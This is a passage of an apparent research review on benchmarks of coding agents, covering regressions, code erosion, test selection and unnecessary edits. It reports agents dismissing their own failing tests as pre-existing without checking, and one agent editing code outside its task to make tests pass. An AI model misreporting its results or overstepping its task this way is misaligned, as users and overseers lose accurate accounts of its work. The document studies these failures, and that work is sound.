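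Other limits tend to have the opposite effect, making the agents look more reliable than they are. The regression rates are closer to lower bounds, because tests don't catch every regression. The projects are also small. The median project had 46 stars on GitHub and 424 lines of code at the start of its first chain, so an agent could often read the whole program before changing it, which is rarely possible in a commercial codebase. The three newest Claude models in the table besides Opus 4.8 could also reproduce 14% to 19% of sampled changes almost word for word from memory, although they didn't do measurably better on the projects they had memorised.

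### Extending one feature

The requests in FeatureArc are larger and more closely connected. In one chain, the first stage adds a command that starts a job and returns its identifier. The second adds a command that waits for the job to finish, and the third lets users supply files. Hidden tests check each stage, and a final set checks the whole feature on the finished code.

Across ten agents, 62.7% of first stages passed, but only 28.5% of whole features worked at the end. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 83.6% of first stages and 49.3% of whole features. Of the 273 runs that passed the last stage, 69 failed the test of the whole feature, so checking only the last stage would have missed those failures.

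Compounding explains the fall for short features. Agents passed 70.1% of later stages when all earlier stages had passed. Multiplying that by the 62.7% pass rate for first stages gives 44%, and agents completed 44.4% of two-stage features. The same calculation overestimates success on longer features. It predicts about 15% for five stages, but only two runs (1.5%) succeeded on features with five or more stages.

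That shortfall may not mean that agents get worse as a feature grows. Only about 13 of the features are that long, and they may be harder. Among runs that were still clean, Wang and colleagues found no decline in the pass rate from one stage to the next.

Recovery was even rarer than in BOBA-Bench. Of the 525 runs with a failed stage, 14 (2.7%) ended with the whole feature working. Agents passed the next stage's new tests 22.6% of the time after failing a stage, compared with 70.2% after passing one. The difference was nearly as large when Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same feature (29.0% compared with 72.6%), so harder stages can't explain most of it. Weaker agents could explain some of it, since they are more likely to fail both stages.

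Wang and colleagues had three models label the agents' logs and checked a sample by hand. They traced 72.9% of failed later stages wholly or partly to a defect in the code from an earlier stage. The agents hardly ever noticed these defects. It seems plausible that early defects would cause later failures when every stage extends the same feature. For example, a command that waits for a job can't work if the command that starts the job returns the wrong identifier.

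Wang and colleagues also describe regressions as uncommon, while BOBA-Bench reports 23% to 43%, partly because the two studies count them differently. Among FeatureArc runs where every stage's new tests had passed, 7.3% ended with some of the feature no longer working. Among runs where the finished feature worked, 3.3% had broken something else in the project. Both figures leave out runs that had already gone wrong in other ways, and both cover only the finished code. BOBA-Bench includes every attempt and counts a break at any point in a much longer chain. Across all FeatureArc runs, 11.1% had broken existing behaviour by the end. The remaining gap may be partly because FeatureArc's agents could still see the conversation in which they wrote the earlier code.

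### Jobs that take hours

Multi-step SWE has the lowest scores of the benchmarks that tested recent models. One of its tasks is to write an interpreter for the Lua programming language in Java and then upgrade it through each version from 5.1 to 5.5. Another is to upgrade an old web application from version 4.0 of the Rails framework to 8.1. Most steps also include tests of behavior established in earlier steps.

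An attempt succeeds only if every step passes when the agent finishes it, so later repairs don't count. Opus 5.5 had the highest success rate of the nine models, at 18.5%. It solved 31.9% of the tasks at least once in four attempts. Every attempt by every model failed on 38 of the 69 tasks.

The tasks average just over eight steps, so 18.5% is roughly what an agent would score if it passed each step 82% of the time. An 82% pass rate is respectable for work of this size, so agents can score low on a long task without being bad at the individual steps or damaging their earlier work.

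Zeng and colleagues have shown that agents seldom finish these projects, but many of the failures may not involve broken code. In 18 of the tasks, the agent has to speed up a library without changing its output, and a step fails unless the new code is faster than the benchmark's own solution.

### Results that newer models have overtaken

SWE-CI, SWE-Milestone and a related benchmark, SWE-EVO, tested older models, so their scores shouldn't be taken as the current limit. The best model on SWE-Milestone was Opus 4.6. Later models have improved quickly, with completion on BOBA-Bench rising from 39.2% for Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, to 61.6% for Opus 5 in July and 66.7% for Opus 5.5 in September.

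Chen and colleagues tested 20 models on SWE-CI. Most had a zero-regression rate below 0.25, meaning they broke working code in more than 75% of tasks. Only two models, both Claude Opus, exceeded 0.5. The 75% figure is a share of tasks, though the press has sometimes reported it as the share of agents that break working code.

Even the correct figure needs careful reading, because a task can run for 20 rounds and no longer counts as free of regressions if one test breaks in any round, even if the programmer repairs it in the next. By the same measure, the models on BOBA-Bench kept 57% to 77% of their chains free of regressions. Newer models probably explain part of that improvement, but the tasks differ too much to say how much.

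Chen and colleagues also report, on thin evidence, that regressions become more frequent but smaller as the rounds go on. They became more frequent for 12 of the 20 models and smaller for 11, about what coin flips would produce.

SWE-Milestone compares isolated and continuous work more directly. Its main score combines how much of the new behaviour works with how much of the old behaviour still works. Deng and colleagues report scores above 80% on isolated tasks, but at most 38.03% when agents worked through the milestones continuously. Gemini 3 Pro fully completed the largest share of milestones, at 13.37%. Agents kept adding features at a steady pace, but regressions accumulated faster than they could fix them. This pattern fits the low repair rates in the newer studies, although it comes from only seven projects.

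*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on single large tasks instead of chains of changes. It gave them the release notes for a project's next version and asked them to make all the changes, editing 21 files on average. The result was graded once, at the end. The best model, GPT-5.4, solved 25% of the 48 tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 22.92%, compared with 72.80% on SWE-bench Verified. No agent had to build on code from an earlier request, so the size of a task can cause a steep drop by itself. Task size probably also explains some of the low scores on FeatureArc, Multi-step SWE and SWE-Milestone.

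## Does agent-written code get harder to change?

Agents often do worse when they build on their own earlier code than when they build on code that people wrote. One possible explanation is that agents' code grows bloated and tangled, which makes every later change harder. Another is that the code is no harder to work with but contains unnoticed faults, which cause new work built on it to fail too. Studies from 2026 found plenty of bloat but linked most of the extra failures to unnoticed faults. None of them followed an agent for more than 20 changes, so they could have missed problems from bloat and tangling that take longer to appear.

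### Bloated and tangled code

The main evidence of bloat comes from *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), which contains 36 programming problems, each with three to eight stages, for a total of 196 stages. The agent starts from an empty directory and extends its own program at each stage in a new conversation. The instructions describe only how the finished program should behave, so the agent has to choose the internal design. It never sees the tests.

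In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. At the first stage, the tool only has to search Python files for text. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, matching by code structure, automatic fixes and three more languages. An agent that writes Python-specific logic throughout the first version will have to rewrite much of it at the second stage.

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, the newest being GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and none solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5 passed the most stages, at 14.8%.

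They scored the code with two measures, neither of which depends on whether the program works. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function. A function without branches scores 1, and each `if` or loop adds 1. Each function *f* gets a "mass" based on its complexity and its number of source lines (SLOC):

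mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √SLOC(*f*)

erosion = total mass of functions with CC above 10 ÷ total mass of all functions

Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

verbosity = lines flagged as wasteful or duplicated ÷ all lines

The flags come from 137 rules for patterns such as variables that the program uses only once. A line that is both flagged and duplicated counts once.

In one of Opus 4.7's programs, the function `main()` grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, and its cyclomatic complexity rose from 13 to 92. Its calculated mass rose from about 80 to about 1,425. The agent had replaced a standard library for reading command-line options with its own loop, which handled each of seven options in two nearly identical branches.

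Erosion increased in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a cyclomatic complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Nearly all the growth in verbosity came from duplication, which increased by 96%, while the density of flagged patterns hardly changed.

### Comparison with human repositories

Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 Python repositories, sampling up to 30 commits from each.

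| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Verbosity rose in | 75.5% | 68% |
| Erosion rose in | 77% | 53% |
| Verbosity added per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Erosion added per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |

The human averages hardly varied with a project's popularity. GPT-5.5 wrote the cleanest code of the 15 models, but its scores of 0.32 for verbosity and 0.49 for erosion were well above the human averages.

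The difference in levels is large, but nobody asked human developers to write these 36 programs. The rates per step aren't really comparable either, because a step for an agent is a whole new stage, while a step for a repository is the gap between two sampled commits. The 137 rules also target waste that Orlanski and colleagues had seen in agents' code, which may raise the agents' verbosity scores. A high score doesn't always mean a project is badly run. Hugging Face's popular transformers library scores 0.45 for verbosity because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models.

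A more important question is whether these scores predict trouble. An appendix to the paper correlates the state of the code at one stage with what happened at the next:

| Property of the code | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
| Share of duplicated code | −0.042 | 0.114 |
| Number of lines | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion barely predicts whether the next change will work, and only weakly predicts what it will cost. Program length predicts both better, though this could be partly because programs are longer in later stages, which may also be harder. When prompts asked for cleaner code, erosion fell substantially but agents didn't pass more stages. SlopCodeBench shows that agents' code gets messier as they extend it, but not that the mess makes their next change fail.

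### The same task on human and agent code

Testing whether the code itself makes a difference requires holding the task fixed and changing only the code it builds on. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* with a method called CodeThread. They took tasks from four benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, and deleted the bodies of the relevant functions. An agent then rewrote those functions from a description.

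The researchers kept the rewritten code only if, like the original, it passed every pass-to-pass test and failed every fail-to-pass test. The same model then attempted the original task twice, once on the human code and once on its own rewrite.

All four models met these conditions on 406 tasks. Adding up the published results for those tasks gives:

| Model | Solved on human code | Solved on its own code | Difference in points |
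|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 216 (53.2%) | 191 (47.0%) | −6.2 |
| GPT-5 | 187 (46.1%) | 187 (46.1%) | 0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 212 (52.2%) | 173 (42.6%) | −9.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 217 (53.4%) | 192 (47.3%) | −6.2 |

The paper's headline figure, a 13.1-point drop, is for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro alone. Some of the other single-benchmark gaps rest on very few tasks. GPT-5's 12.5-point drop on FeatBench, for example, is two tasks out of 16. The overall pattern is more solid. The full data has 454 cases where a model solved a task on only one version of the code, and in 64.3% of them it was the human-written version.

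Patel and colleagues then looked for properties of the code that predicted which version would fail. When the agent had changed how the code checked its input or handled errors, the odds that the human version was the one that worked were 1.83 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). A typical change of this kind makes a function return an empty value where the original raised an error. Differences in complexity and length between the agent's rewritten functions and the human ones didn't predict which would fail, with odds ratios between 0.92 and 1.03.

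This fits the unnoticed-faults explanation better than the tangled-code one, because the agent had changed what the code did and the tests had missed it. But it leaves most of the gap unexplained, since a model judge traced the later failure to such a change in only about a fifth of the cases it examined. Some of the changes may not be faults, because people wrote the later task and its hidden tests with the human code in mind. A function that raises a different type of error could be sensible and still fail those tests.

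The tests may have missed much else. According to Cuadron and Gupta, only 49.1% of the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks have any pass-to-pass tests, compared with 97.8% in SWE-bench Verified. Without such tests, a broken function could easily meet the conditions, since it only had to fail the fail-to-pass tests. The four models together solved 89 fewer tasks on their own code, 70 of them in SWE-Bench Pro. Their average drop was 6.8 points there and 3.8 points on SWE-bench Verified. Weak checking could account for part of the gap, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

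### Code that already fails its tests

Pan, Zhang and colleagues tested the second explanation more directly in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026). Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks from 50 Python repositories. Agents attempted each task after the first twice, once on the developers' code and once on the code the agents had produced in the earlier tasks. The researchers tested five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Every task began in a new session.

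On the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the results differed by only 1.8 points. On later tasks, agents solved 5.6 points fewer on their own code (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). If the tests of earlier tasks must pass as well, the gap grows to 14 points. Pan and colleagues then divided the later tasks by whether the agent's starting code passed the earlier tests:

| Agent's starting code | Cases | All tests pass, from developers' code | All tests pass, from agent's code | Gap on the new task alone |
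|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |

So 68% of the starting points were already failing, and the disadvantage was almost entirely in that group. Part of the drop from 23.7% to 1.9% comes from counting inherited failures against the agent. The gap on the new task alone excludes those failures.

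In one example, an agent working on a library that reads patches had to add a function that accepts text. The agent's code split the text into lines and dropped the line endings, and the hidden tests failed. The next task was to let another part of the library accept text. The agent solved it when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it copied the faulty line-splitting and failed again.

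The 68% includes many requests that had never worked, since these systems solved only about 43% of the first tasks on average, so it isn't the rate at which agents break working code. In 28% of the failing cases, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task. Another 26% involved missing names or mismatched parameters, which the short instructions may not always have specified. But when Pan and colleagues looked only at cases where the code ran and gave wrong results, agents still solved 4.4 points fewer new tasks. Stronger agents leave fewer failures behind. In BOBA-Bench, models carried an earlier failure into 14% to 28% of their requests.

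Where the starting code passed its tests, the disadvantage disappeared or became too small to detect. Pan and colleagues set aside 28 cases in which the new task was already solved or they couldn't check whether it was. In the remaining 619, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code by the stricter measure, with an interval from −0.5 to +6.1. The researchers conclude that any disadvantage is at most half a point, but that holds only for the stricter measure. When only the new task is counted, the interval is −3.8 to +1.6, so a loss of nearly four points is still possible.

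Passing tests also doesn't guarantee that earlier work was complete. In another example, an agent had to make a scheduling library run on Python 3. The developers had defined a replacement for an outdated function, `xrange`, for the whole file, while the agent changed only the existing calls to it. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next, but later code from the project's history used `xrange` again and crashed on the agent's version. The example is a little unfair to the agent, because the developers wrote that later code knowing the replacement existed.

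Pan and colleagues also checked whether six properties of an agent's earlier change, including its size and complexity, predicted failure on the next task. None did, but with only 36 such failures, they could have detected only a strong effect. When the earlier change was simpler, the agent succeeded more often on tasks it had failed when starting from the developers' code. This somewhat supports the view that structure matters, but it is one of four clear associations among 24 estimates, and about one would be expected by chance.

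### Authorship and verification

The groups in SWE-Maintain also differ in difficulty. Even when agents started from the developers' code, they fully succeeded on 23.7% of tasks in one group and 54.3% in the other. Cuadron and Gupta address this more directly with two experiments on their chains, one varying who wrote the code and the other varying whether it was correct.

The first experiment compared two versions of a repository at the same point in a chain of requests. Developers had written one, and the agent had written the other, retrying each request until it passed the hidden tests. The agent then attempted the next request eight times on each version. Across eleven models, success on agent code ranged from 3.6 points lower than on developer code to 0.8 points higher, and averaged 1 point lower. For three models (Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2), the drop was larger than chance would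 explain. Showing the agents the tests from earlier requests raised success by 4 to 5 points for the two models with clean data, but it helped equally on both versions.

The result leaves out requests for which the agent never produced passing code. The code it covers was also checked against a hidden test suite, which few users have.

In the second experiment, five models failed the next request's own tests 18 percentage points more often, on average, when they continued after a silent miss than after a request that had passed. That comparison exaggerates the damage, because hard requests tend to follow one another. If a project's date handling is complicated, an agent may fail two date-related requests in a row even if someone repairs its first attempt in between.

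To separate the two effects, Cuadron and Gupta had three of the models attempt the same requests, starting from the developers' code as it stood at the same point. If the requests themselves were hard, the models should have failed just as often when starting from that code.

| Model | After a silent miss | After a verified request | Same requests on developers' code | Difference on the same requests (95% interval) |
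|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.8% | 3.8% | 13.1% | 8.7 points (−2.2 to 20.4) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% | 4.3% | 13.5% | 15.0 points (5.7 to 24.8) |
| Kimi K3 | 25.0% | 9.6% | 5.6% | 19.4 points (12.4 to 27.2) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.4% | 16.9% | not tested | |
| GLM-5.2 | 29.3% | 11.9% | not tested | |

Harder requests accounted for about half of the apparent damage for Fable 5, and the rest could be chance. They accounted for none of it for Kimi K3. The range of 9 to 19 points therefore describes three quite different models, and it isn't a portion of the 18-point average because that average covers all five.

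This control replaces the agent's faulty code with developers' correct code, so on its own it couldn't show whether correctness or authorship mattered. The first experiment indicates fairly clearly that it was correctness, because for these three models authorship made a difference of only −2.3 to +0.8 points when the code was correct. The runs also differed in smaller ways. For example, those on the developers' code used new conversations, while the others continued an existing one.

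The differences were still 14 to 26 points when the next request didn't touch the code of the missed request. If the harm came only from building directly on a fault, the differences should have been smaller. The intervals are wide, but the result is plausible because a repository with one known fault may well have others that the tests don't reveal.

Failures also became more common as known faults accumulated. GPT-6 Astra failed 8% of requests when the existing code had no open faults, 16% when it had one, 30% when it had two and 40% when it had three. Harder chains probably explain part of the increase.

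### How far the explanations conflict

The studies' findings conflict less than their explanations. SlopCodeBench's own correlations suggest that agents' code can become more tangled while their next change remains about as likely to work. The studies disagree most clearly about code that passes its tests. Patel and colleagues found that agents did worse on it, while the other two studies found little or no difference. Besides the missing pass-to-pass tests, Patel and colleagues used older models and drew many of their tasks from larger, professional codebases. It is unclear which of these differences matters most.

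The two explanations might also be linked. If tangled code leads agents to make mistakes, comparing only code that passes its tests will hide this harm by excluding the cases where a mistake occurred. The near-zero correlation between erosion and the next pass rate is evidence against a strong link, but it covers at most eight stages.

Cuadron and Gupta report results for five models in the longest check on verified code. The difference between agent and human code averaged −0.8 points after four earlier requests and +0.1 after 14, so there was no sign that agent code became harder to change as requests accumulated. However, each model's figure after 14 requests is uncertain by several points, and the repositories are small. An agent may cope with tangled code in them that it could not handle in a codebase a thousand times the size.

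The structure of agent-written code could also make changes more expensive without making them fail. In SWE-Maintain, agents that solved a task from both starting points used only about 3% more tokens when they started from their own code, although OpenHands used 19% more. In SlopCodeBench, the average cost per stage more than doubled from the first stage to the last, but the programs had also grown.

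All four studies measured how well agents handle code written by agents. Patel and colleagues considered having people do the second task but decided they would have to recruit too many developers. Bloat may matter more to people, who have to read the code before they can review or repair it. A developer who fixes a bug in duplicated code has to find every copy, and the tests may exercise only one.

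## Why do agents break what they were not asked to touch?

Agents seem to break existing behaviour mainly because they don't know anyone relies on it, and because the tests they run don't cover it. They also often edit code that needs no change, though nobody has measured how many of those edits break something. Most of the evidence comes from agents' logs and test results, which show what happened before a break but rarely prove what caused it.

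### What goes wrong first

In the BOBA-Bench chains, the ten agents failed 4,787 requests on their first attempts. Cuadron and Gupta had a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, assign each failure one cause based on the request, the agent's changes and log, and the failing tests. The table separates the first failure in each chain from later ones, which may build on code that is already faulty.

| Cause, according to the judge | First failures | Later failures |
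|---|---|---|
| Broke existing behaviour | 44.0% | 19.3% |
| Left part of the request undone | 10.6% | 15.9% |
| Wrong logic | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Did not connect the new code properly | 5.4% | 7.7% |
| Other mistakes by the agent | 3.6% | 4.9% |
| Suspected fault in the test or request | 24.3% | 38.0% |
| No label | 1.6% | 3.6% |

Regressions lead the first column partly because the judge splits the other failures into several rows. More than half of first failures affected only the new request. In 38.5% of first failures, the new request's tests all passed and only older behaviour broke, so a user who tried only the new feature would have found nothing wrong.

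The labels are rough. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 chose the same label for only 55% of 275 failures from an earlier round of the study. When they disagreed, they had usually described the same mechanism but labeled it differently. The regression row is the most trustworthy because the test results give almost the same share without a judge.

### Lost context

Of the failures that the judge labelled as regressions, 1,251 broke a test of existing behaviour. In 1,111 of those (89%), the test came from an earlier request in the same chain, so the agent had broken something it built itself but had no memory of building. Another 126 broke only the project's original tests. When a chain's first failure broke earlier work, the nearest affected request was typically three requests back, and about a third of all first-failure regressions reached back five or more requests.

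One example comes from cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. Request 8 asked for three decorators, which are labels placed above a function to change how the program treats it. Using either `@app.argument` or `@app.option` alone had to register the function as a command, and GPT-5.6 Sol built this correctly. Request 9 asked for the three decorators to work together on one function, with `@app.command` completing the registration. It didn't mention decorators used alone.

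In its new conversation, the agent looked for "prior compatibility expectations". The project's history showed that the latest commit, which was the agent's own work on request 8, had added the decorators. The agent concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve" and rewrote `@app.argument` and `@app.option` so that they only stored information for `@app.command` to use. It then tried the combined form, saw all 41 of the application's visible tests pass, and submitted. The new hidden test also passed, but two hidden tests from request 8 failed because a decorator used alone no longer registered anything. Those two tests were still failing at the end of the chain.

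The agent checked the history, but a commit doesn't show which of its changes someone had asked for. Request 9 was also easy to misread. Four other models broke the same two tests on their first attempts, while five got it right. Cuadron and Gupta picked this case for its clarity, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning is.

The 89% figure probably overstates the role of memory. At an average request, about 42 of the 93 tests of existing behaviour came from earlier requests, so agents did break their own work disproportionately often. But agents could run the project's original tests and repair any damage before submitting, while the tests for earlier requests stayed hidden. Successive requests also tend to change the same files. An agent with a perfect memory might therefore show some of the same pattern.

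Cuadron and Gupta tested memory more directly in a side experiment on false alarms. They sometimes told an agent that its correct work had failed and gave it another round to fix it, so any break came from the extra round.

| Model | Correct submissions that drew a false alarm | Rounds that broke something, same conversation | Rounds that broke something, new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 in 10 | 2.0% | 7.0% |
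| GPT-6 Astra | 1 in 10 | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 in 2 | 1.6% | 4.0% |

Keeping the conversation did better in two of the three comparisons. The GPT-5.6 Sol figures are based on only about 3 and 10 breaks. Unlike the others, the runs with a new conversation continued after a failure, so some of their extra rounds started from faulty code.

Memory of the earlier conversation seems to matter less for the new work itself. After a silent miss, three models attempted the next request both in the old conversation and in a new one. Fable 5 failed the tests for that request 4.1 percentage points more often in the new conversation. For Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference could be due to chance.

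### Running the wrong tests

An agent can protect behaviour it doesn't know about by running the right tests, but older agents were poor at choosing them. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of five repair agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

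Three of the agents followed a fixed sequence of steps and ran existing tests on most tasks. MASAI did so on more than 85% of tasks, but it ran a relevant test file in only 4% of cases. Agentless asked a model to filter the tests and ran a relevant file in 45% of cases. AutoCodeRover ran a relevant file in 100% of cases because it ran every test by default. The other two agents, SWE-Agent and OpenHands, chose what to run and ran existing tests less often.

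Ceka and colleagues counted a test file as relevant if it contained any of the task's pass-to-pass tests. This definition is narrow because those tests come only from files that the human fix edited. Agents solved a larger share of the tasks on which they ran a relevant test file, but this doesn't show that the tests helped, because an agent that has found the right part of the code is also more likely to find its tests.

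Some newer agents have trouble starting the tests. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent working on the web framework Django that failed eight times to run one group of tests because it kept using a general Django command that couldn't find the module. When it used the project's own test script, all 31 tests passed. Another agent ran the same test suite 22 times without changing the code again, until it ran out of steps.

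Running every test avoids having to choose among them but can take too long in a large project. *PerfAgent* (2026), a system for speeding up existing code, uses a tool that records which code each test executes. After every edit, it runs only the tests that reach the changed code and reports any failures to the agent. Compared with the full suite, this cut the number of tests run by 66% to 99% on one benchmark and by 47% to 98% on another. The final patches were also correct more often than when the agent chose its own tests. Alonso and colleagues similarly give the agent a searchable map from code to the tests that a change could break. Neither method can find a break that no existing test covers.

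### False comfort from passing tests

The agents on BOBA-Bench ran some kind of test before 97% of 55,487 submissions. Submissions that followed a passing test run still failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions.

That comparison slightly understates the difference, because the 8.6% includes the submissions with a passing run. About 59% of the failures came after a passing run, which implies that roughly 9% of the remaining submissions failed. The gap is still less than one percentage point.

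This shows that a passing test run is very weak evidence that the work is right. Without any tests, though, the same agents might have submitted many more faults. An agent usually tests, fixes what it finds and tests again, and the census covers only the final code.

Running the project's whole suite didn't make a submission noticeably safer either. In a separate sample of 600 submissions by five models, agents had run the suite before 85% of the silent misses and 80% of the accepted submissions. The suite didn't include the hidden tests for the new request or for earlier ones, so it couldn't detect many of the faults the graders found.

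FeatureArc shows the same weakness on larger requests. Wang and colleagues found that 52.7% of stages passed the hidden tests for new behaviour when the agent's last test run had passed, compared with 45.2% when it had failed. The agents' own tests also rarely covered earlier stages, where a regression would appear.

On TensorBench, code could pass most of the agent's own tests and still fail. Yan and Kjolstad report that in 68.6% of Claude 4.7's failed runs, the code passed at least 90% of the tests the agent had written. In 61 of its 155 failed runs, Qwen3 broke an old test and added no new ones.

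### Edits that nobody needed

Any edit can break something, so an unnecessary edit adds risk without any benefit. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents make such edits, using a benchmark called FixedBench. For each of 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the researchers applied the human fix and then gave agents the original bug report, so the right response was to leave the code alone. Changes to comments, documentation and tests didn't count against the agent.

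Five models, run in four harnesses, made unnecessary code changes in 35% to 65% of cases. The conditions made it easier to avoid such changes, because the tests were ready to run and the latest commit in the project's history was the fix. When Sonnet 4.6 had no history and had to set up the project itself, it made unnecessary changes in 50% of cases instead of 35%.

The researchers also tried adding instructions to the bug report. The table shows how often each model then changed code that needed no change.

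| Added instruction | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| Edit the code to address the issue | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then fix it | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then fix it or report that it is gone | 19.5% | 11.5% |

Telling the agent to reproduce the issue first didn't help Sonnet 4.6 and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. With this instruction, Sonnet 4.6 noticed more often that the bug was already fixed (79.5% of cases, up from 68.0%), but the instruction also told it to fix the issue, and it often changed something anyway. Adding explicit permission to make no change hardly affected how often it noticed (81.0%) but cut the needless edits by nearly half. More reasoning made no clear difference for GPT-5.4 mini, the only model tested at several levels of effort.

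Gloaguen and colleagues attribute the habit to training on tasks that nearly always require a change. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

The better instruction, which permits the agent to make no change, also led agents to leave broken code alone more often. In another 150 tasks, the researchers applied a faulty fix instead of the correct one, so the code still needed work. Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone in 70.7% of these tasks with no added instruction and in 81.3% with permission to make no change. For GPT-5.4 mini, the rate rose from about 77% to 94%. The agents had trouble telling a finished repair from an unfinished one, and the instruction mostly shifted their mistakes from changing working code to leaving broken code alone.

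FixedBench counts needless edits, whether or not they break anything, and some were harmless. A model judge found that 47.1% of Sonnet 4.6's runs with needless edits included a change that had no effect on behaviour. In 87.1% of those runs, the agent fixed a similar problem that the bug report hadn't described, which seems more dangerous. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* cites research that found larger changes tend to contain more defects, but that research predates coding agents.

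In a clear case from one BOBA-Bench chain, an unrequested edit broke code in lkml, a library that reads and writes files in a data-modelling language. An early request had specified an output format without a colon. Two requests later, Fable 5 added a function for writing lists, as asked, and ran the project's tests. Two old tests failed because they still required the colon. The agent confirmed that they had failed before its change and noted that the code was outside its task. It then added the colon anyway so that all the tests would pass, which broke two hidden tests from earlier requests.

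The failure was partly due to the benchmark, which had updated the old tests only in its hidden copy. But real projects contain outdated tests too. The other nine models passed the same request on their first attempts, and Fable 5 removed the fault three requests later.

### Why two benchmarks disagree about regressions

FeatureArc's regression rates of 3.3% and 7.3% are far below the 35.2% average on BOBA-Bench. The table compares them with a second BOBA-Bench figure, whose definition is closer to FeatureArc's.

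| Measure | Conversation | Requests | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOBA-Bench: any working test broke at any point | New for each request | 20 | 35.2% of attempts |
| BOBA-Bench: the first failure broke only the project's original tests | New for each request | 20 | 3.7% of first attempts |
| FeatureArc: the feature works, but something older broke | Kept | 3.6 on average | 3.3% of runs with a working feature |
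| FeatureArc: every stage worked when built, but the finished feature doesn't | Kept | 3.6 on average | 7.3% of runs in which every stage's new tests passed |

Much of the conflict comes from definitions. FeatureArc's 3.3% covers only behaviour that existed before the agent started on the feature. Cases where a later stage breaks an earlier one go into the 7.3% instead. On BOBA-Bench, most regressions are damage to the agent's own earlier work. The closest match to the 3.3% is the 3.7% of first attempts (103 of 2,800) in which the first failure broke only original tests. This figure leaves out original tests that broke later in a chain or together with the agent's own work.

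Chain length explains much of the rest. If the risk is the same at every request, a 35.2% chance of a regression over 20 requests equals about 2.1% per request. Over 3.6 requests, that risk would give a 7.5% chance, close to FeatureArc's 7.3%. The match is only approximate because the two benchmarks count differently. FeatureArc's requests are also nearly six times as large, so one might have expected a higher risk per request.

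The size of the requests also affects what share of failures are regressions. FeatureArc's agents failed more than a third of first stages, so most of their trouble was in building the new behaviour. BOBA-Bench's agents usually managed its smaller requests, so regressions make up a larger share of their failures. Results from other benchmarks vary even more. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), which describes an agent for repairing single bugs, classes only 6 of 126 unsolved tasks (4.8%) as regressions. However, it puts each failure in a single category, so a patch that both missed the bug and broke something else may not be among the six. On TensorBench, regressions accounted for 44% to 65% of failures, depending on the agent.

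Memory may explain some of the remaining difference, but keeping the conversation doesn't prevent regressions. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 12 models develop software over two to eight stages in one conversation, with reports of any failures along the way. Of the requirements that had worked and were checked again, 11.4% later failed. The share of tasks with a regression could be higher, because the average task ended with about four groups of requirements.

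## How do agents account for failing tests?

When their own tests fail, coding agents usually say the failure is unrelated to their work or existed before it, and they seldom check. On FeatureArc, 367 stages ended with a failing test, and Wang and colleagues found that agents dismissed the failure in 321 of them (87.5%). The agent had run the test on its starting code in only 23 of those 321 stages. Some dismissals are probably correct, since tests sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the latest change. With most faults, however, the agent finishes without noticing anything wrong, so it has no failure to dismiss.

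### How to check the claim

"This failure is pre-existing" is a claim about what a test did before the change, so a baseline run can confirm or refute it.

1. Commit the agent's changes, then open the commit it started from in a separate copy of the repository.
2. Run the failing tests there with the same command and in the same environment, several times in case they are flaky.
3. Compare the results. A test that passes on the old code and fails on the new code points to the change, unless the request called for the new behaviour. If it fails on both, compare the error messages in case a new fault is hiding behind the old one.
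4. If the failure is older than the change, run the test on the code as it stood before each earlier session, in case the agent caused it then, as with the refund test in the earlier example.

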